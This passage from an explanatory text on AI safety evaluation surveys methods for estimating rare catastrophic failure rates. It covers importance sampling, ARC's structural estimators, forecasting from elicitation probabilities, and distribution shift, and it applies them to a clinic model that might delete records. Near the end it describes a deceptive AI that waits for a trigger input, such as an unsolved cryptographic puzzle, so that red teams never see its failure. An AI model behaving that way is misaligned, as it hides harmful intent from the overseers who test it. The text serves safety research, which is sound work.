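Someone has to find and label those inputs. Reviewing only the requests the classifier flagged wouldn't work, because the misses are among the requests it didn't flag. At ten seconds per request, one reviewer would need about four working years to get through the 3 million requests required to certify a miss rate of 1%.

Wrong labels can make the measured miss rate too high or too low. If one in 100 inputs labeled "high-stakes" is actually harmless, a perfect classifier will let it through and appear to miss 1%. If the reviewer overlooks "backup_old" for the same reason the classifier does, that miss isn't counted. McKenzie and colleagues' reviewers agreed on only 78% of examples, so labels of that quality could not be used to confirm a miss rate of 0.1%.

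The developer can avoid most of this work by writing high-stakes requests instead of waiting for them. At the clinic, one request in 10,000 could destroy irreplaceable records, and the risk limit allowed errors on at most one in 1,000 of those requests. The developer could show that the model meets this limit with about 3,000 error-free trials on invented deletion requests, instead of 30 million ordinary requests. This works only if the developer knows how common such deletions are and the invented requests resemble real ones.

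### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling is the general form of this shortcut. The tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, q(x) its probability in the test, and F(x) = 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in ordinary use is then the average, over inputs drawn from q, of

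[p(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

Suppose half of 10,000 test requests ask to delete the only copy of something, and one in 10,000 requests does so in ordinary use. These deletions are 5,000 times as common in the test, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. If the student fails on five, the estimated rate is 5 × (1/5,000) ÷ 10,000, or one in ten million. It would take about 50 million ordinary requests to see five such failures.

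The method can go badly wrong if q rarely or never samples some kind of failure. Suppose the student also overwrites records during software updates, and the developer didn't think of this. The estimate will leave those failures out, however many deletions the developer tests. If q includes a few updates, most tests will still miss the problem, and an occasional test will catch one failure with an enormous weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

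Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token, such as a Spanish word fragment, as the most likely next token. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution to find the true probabilities. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once in ordinary sampling.

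Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients guiding the search for inputs more likely to produce the target token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations or output scores without searching. The better of these two split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates and the recombination method the second best.

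That ranking has since become less secure. Importance sampling often returned zero, and before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that can handle zeros, and importance sampling no longer ranked first.

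The paper's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. For example, it can estimate a probability of one in a billion as the product of nine successive one-in-ten steps. It did best or tied for best when the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the rule penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An operator deciding whether to leave patient records to a student would probably prefer the recombination method for that reason.

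### Random outputs to a fixed request

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may handle a request correctly a thousand times and then fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful questions to several open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness.

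To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers, researchers altered a model's activations to make such answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. If the original model gives a certain answer once in a million attempts and the altered one gives it once in ten, each occurrence in the altered model's samples counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

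Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the most easily verified events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for so few samples, but a developer who gets an estimate of one in ten million might have a student that fails once in 600,000 attempts.

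### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling has to find some failures before it can weight them. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is infeasible, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled string of 256 bits. There is no practical way to find an input that produces a particular string, but we can still estimate that string's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

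ARC hopes to do something similar for catastrophes by estimating their probability from a network's structure. Its 2024 proposal first joins the assistant M and the catastrophe detector C into one network, C(M(x)), which outputs 1 when the assistant's action on input x would be catastrophic. The problem is then to estimate how often this network outputs 1 when x comes from a given distribution.

The simplest version of the estimator, which needs no example of a catastrophe, describes the inputs by a bell-shaped distribution, recording the average of each quantity and how the quantities vary together. It calculates how the first layer would change that distribution, approximates the result with another bell-shaped distribution, and passes this to the next layer. After the last layer, it computes the probability that the output is 1.

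Suppose C flags an action only when its internal representation is too large in 20 particular directions at once, and for each direction the estimator has found a feature of M that causes this. If each feature is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, all 20 are active together with probability

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

No test could observe a rate that low. The estimate depends almost entirely on assuming that the features are independent. If they always activated together, the probability would be one in 100, and if they activated in two independent groups of ten, it would be one in 10,000.

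#### Two flaws and a barrier

ARC considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for two reasons. The first is that it doesn't track how the network computed each quantity. For example, a network might compute some complicated yes-or-no property of its input in one layer and again in the next, then output 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the true probability of that output is 1. The estimator treats the answers as two independent coin flips and arrives at one half. To avoid this error, it would have to model all the layers together.

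The other flaw appears when the estimator tries to do that. Some combinations of activations cannot occur on any input. If the estimator gives them any probability, it will predict failures of internal consistency checks that always pass. If it rules them all out, its estimate equals the true failure rate on some set of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if that set includes a catastrophic input. Suppose a function is equally likely to be harmless on all N possible inputs or harmful on exactly one, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of the harmful share is 1/(2N), but this estimator must usually give zero. ARC suggests keeping only summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any actual distribution could have produced them.

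Complexity theory also limits how well failure rates can be estimated. Accurately estimating how often an arbitrary program outputs 1 is at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. For instance, an assistant might act catastrophically only when its input satisfies every clause of a logical puzzle. If the puzzle has 100 clauses and a random input satisfies each with probability 7/8, treating the clauses as independent gives an estimated failure rate of about 1.6 in a million. That is the correct average over randomly chosen puzzles, but it could be far too low if training had selected a puzzle with many solutions.

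ARC doesn't think its estimates need to be accurate in every case. It hopes to start by treating the network as random, then correct the estimate using the information that training used to shape the network. If a model sometimes decides to cause harm, something in its training must have produced that tendency, and the estimate could take it into account. This is a reasonable hope, but ARC had no method for doing this, and in 2024 it acknowledged that the methods it tested had not beaten importance sampling.

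#### Results on random networks

ARC has since shown that structural estimates can beat ordinary sampling in a much simpler setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. Their method passes averages, correlations and higher-order corrections through the layers. On networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had around 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling with the same compute. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

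The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

Because these estimates are differentiable, a developer could in principle train a network to lower its estimated catastrophe rate without seeing a catastrophe. As a first test, the researchers distilled a random teacher network 16 units wide into a student 8 units wide without running any samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary distillation.

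They list trained networks as a key challenge, along with inputs that have no mathematical formula. The clinic's student has both problems. ARC's researchers conjecture that a structural method can match any sampling method if it has access to the network's training history. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the "matching sampling principle". If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. No one has yet shown that this is possible for such programs.

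### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A test with no failures may still contain some requests with a one in 10,000 chance and others with a one in a million chance. To extrapolate, they look at how fast the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

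Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest one in 100 each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of failure, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when requests are ten times rarer. If that continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a one in 460 chance of failure (an exponent of about 2.7), and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a one in 60 chance. Jones and colleagues extrapolate in this way by fitting a line to the ten highest results. They use a transformed scale on which extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts a straight line for many distributions.

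They tested the forecasts mainly on attempts to get instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances from Claude models. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer and got reliable forecasts for unseen paraphrases of their questions.

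*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training a model so that its riskiest results fall closer to the forecast line, using only changes that would lower the risk on a task.

All these forecasts work only if the danger builds up gradually across requests, which may well not be true of confident mistakes. A student that is 60% sure it should keep one folder and 90% sure about another gives some warning. But if a student handles every folder in the test safely and is certain to delete any folder named "backup_old", its elicitation probability would be close to zero on every test request and close to 1 on a request involving that folder. The ten highest test results could not predict the deletion.

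### When the inputs change

Every estimate in this section applies to a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose one in 10,000 requests could lead the student to wrongly delete a sole copy, and it does so in one of every 1,000 of those. When the clinic moves to new servers, staff start clearing out old folders, and the share of such requests rises to one in 100. The overall failure rate rises from one in ten million to one in 100,000, although the student hasn't changed.

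If no input becomes more than w times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of w. With an estimated failure rate of one in a billion, inputs could become up to a thousand times as likely without the rate exceeding one in a million. This is a good reason to want estimates far below the rate an operator can accept. But the guarantee fails for inputs that had zero probability in the original distribution, such as requests involving a tool the student didn't have during the test.

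Small changes in wording can matter as much as new tools. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite their questions without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one question harmfully was about 5 in a trillion, but for the worst of 25 rewrites it was 1.5 in 1,000. Estimates of how often prompts cause severe resource use also varied substantially with the distribution of prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which covers 10 open models and two frontier models.

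ARC suggests estimating the probability of failure over a broad distribution, for instance by adding noise to the training inputs or by treating a red team's whole procedure as a source of random inputs. A red team that has found no failures still has some probability of finding one, and a structural method might estimate that probability. A broader distribution covers more unexpected inputs, but it may consist mostly of inputs that no user would ever send, and it can still omit an input that causes a serious failure. ARC's example is a deceptive system that waits for a particular input it expects to see later, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. The red team can't generate that input, so an estimate based on the red team's distribution would not include the failure.

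### What an estimate could decide

A bound from clean trials can set the floor on the student's error rate. With f = 3/N, the rule to escalate any input with L above c/f becomes: escalate when

L > cN/3.

If the escalation cost is 1, 3,000 clean trials on one kind of deletion would let the student handle those deletions without escalating when the error cost is at most 1,000. Deleting the patient records has an error cost of 100,000, so it would need 300,000 clean trials. An operator who can't run that many should keep escalating those deletions.

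Estimates from importance sampling or forecasting could justify a lower floor with fewer trials, but the operator should use a cautious upper limit instead of the best guess.

Such an estimate could also help an operator decide how much to escalate. In the earlier example, a stakes classifier with a 1% false alarm rate was worth using only if the student got more than about 0.23% of high-stakes inputs wrong. Suppose the developer estimates 0.1%, and the estimate could be off by the factor of 16 that Yang and colleagues found. The true rate could then be anywhere from 0.006% to 1.6%, so the operator couldn't tell whether the classifier was worth using. Estimates this rough would still show that deletions are riskier than appointment letters if their failure rates differ by a factor of 1,000, so the operator could at least have the stronger system check deletions first.

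Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probabilities while a system is in use. Recent requests reflect changes such as the server move, which a test before deployment can't capture. If the highest probabilities this week are well above the forecast, the operator can lower the stakes threshold before the student destroys anything.
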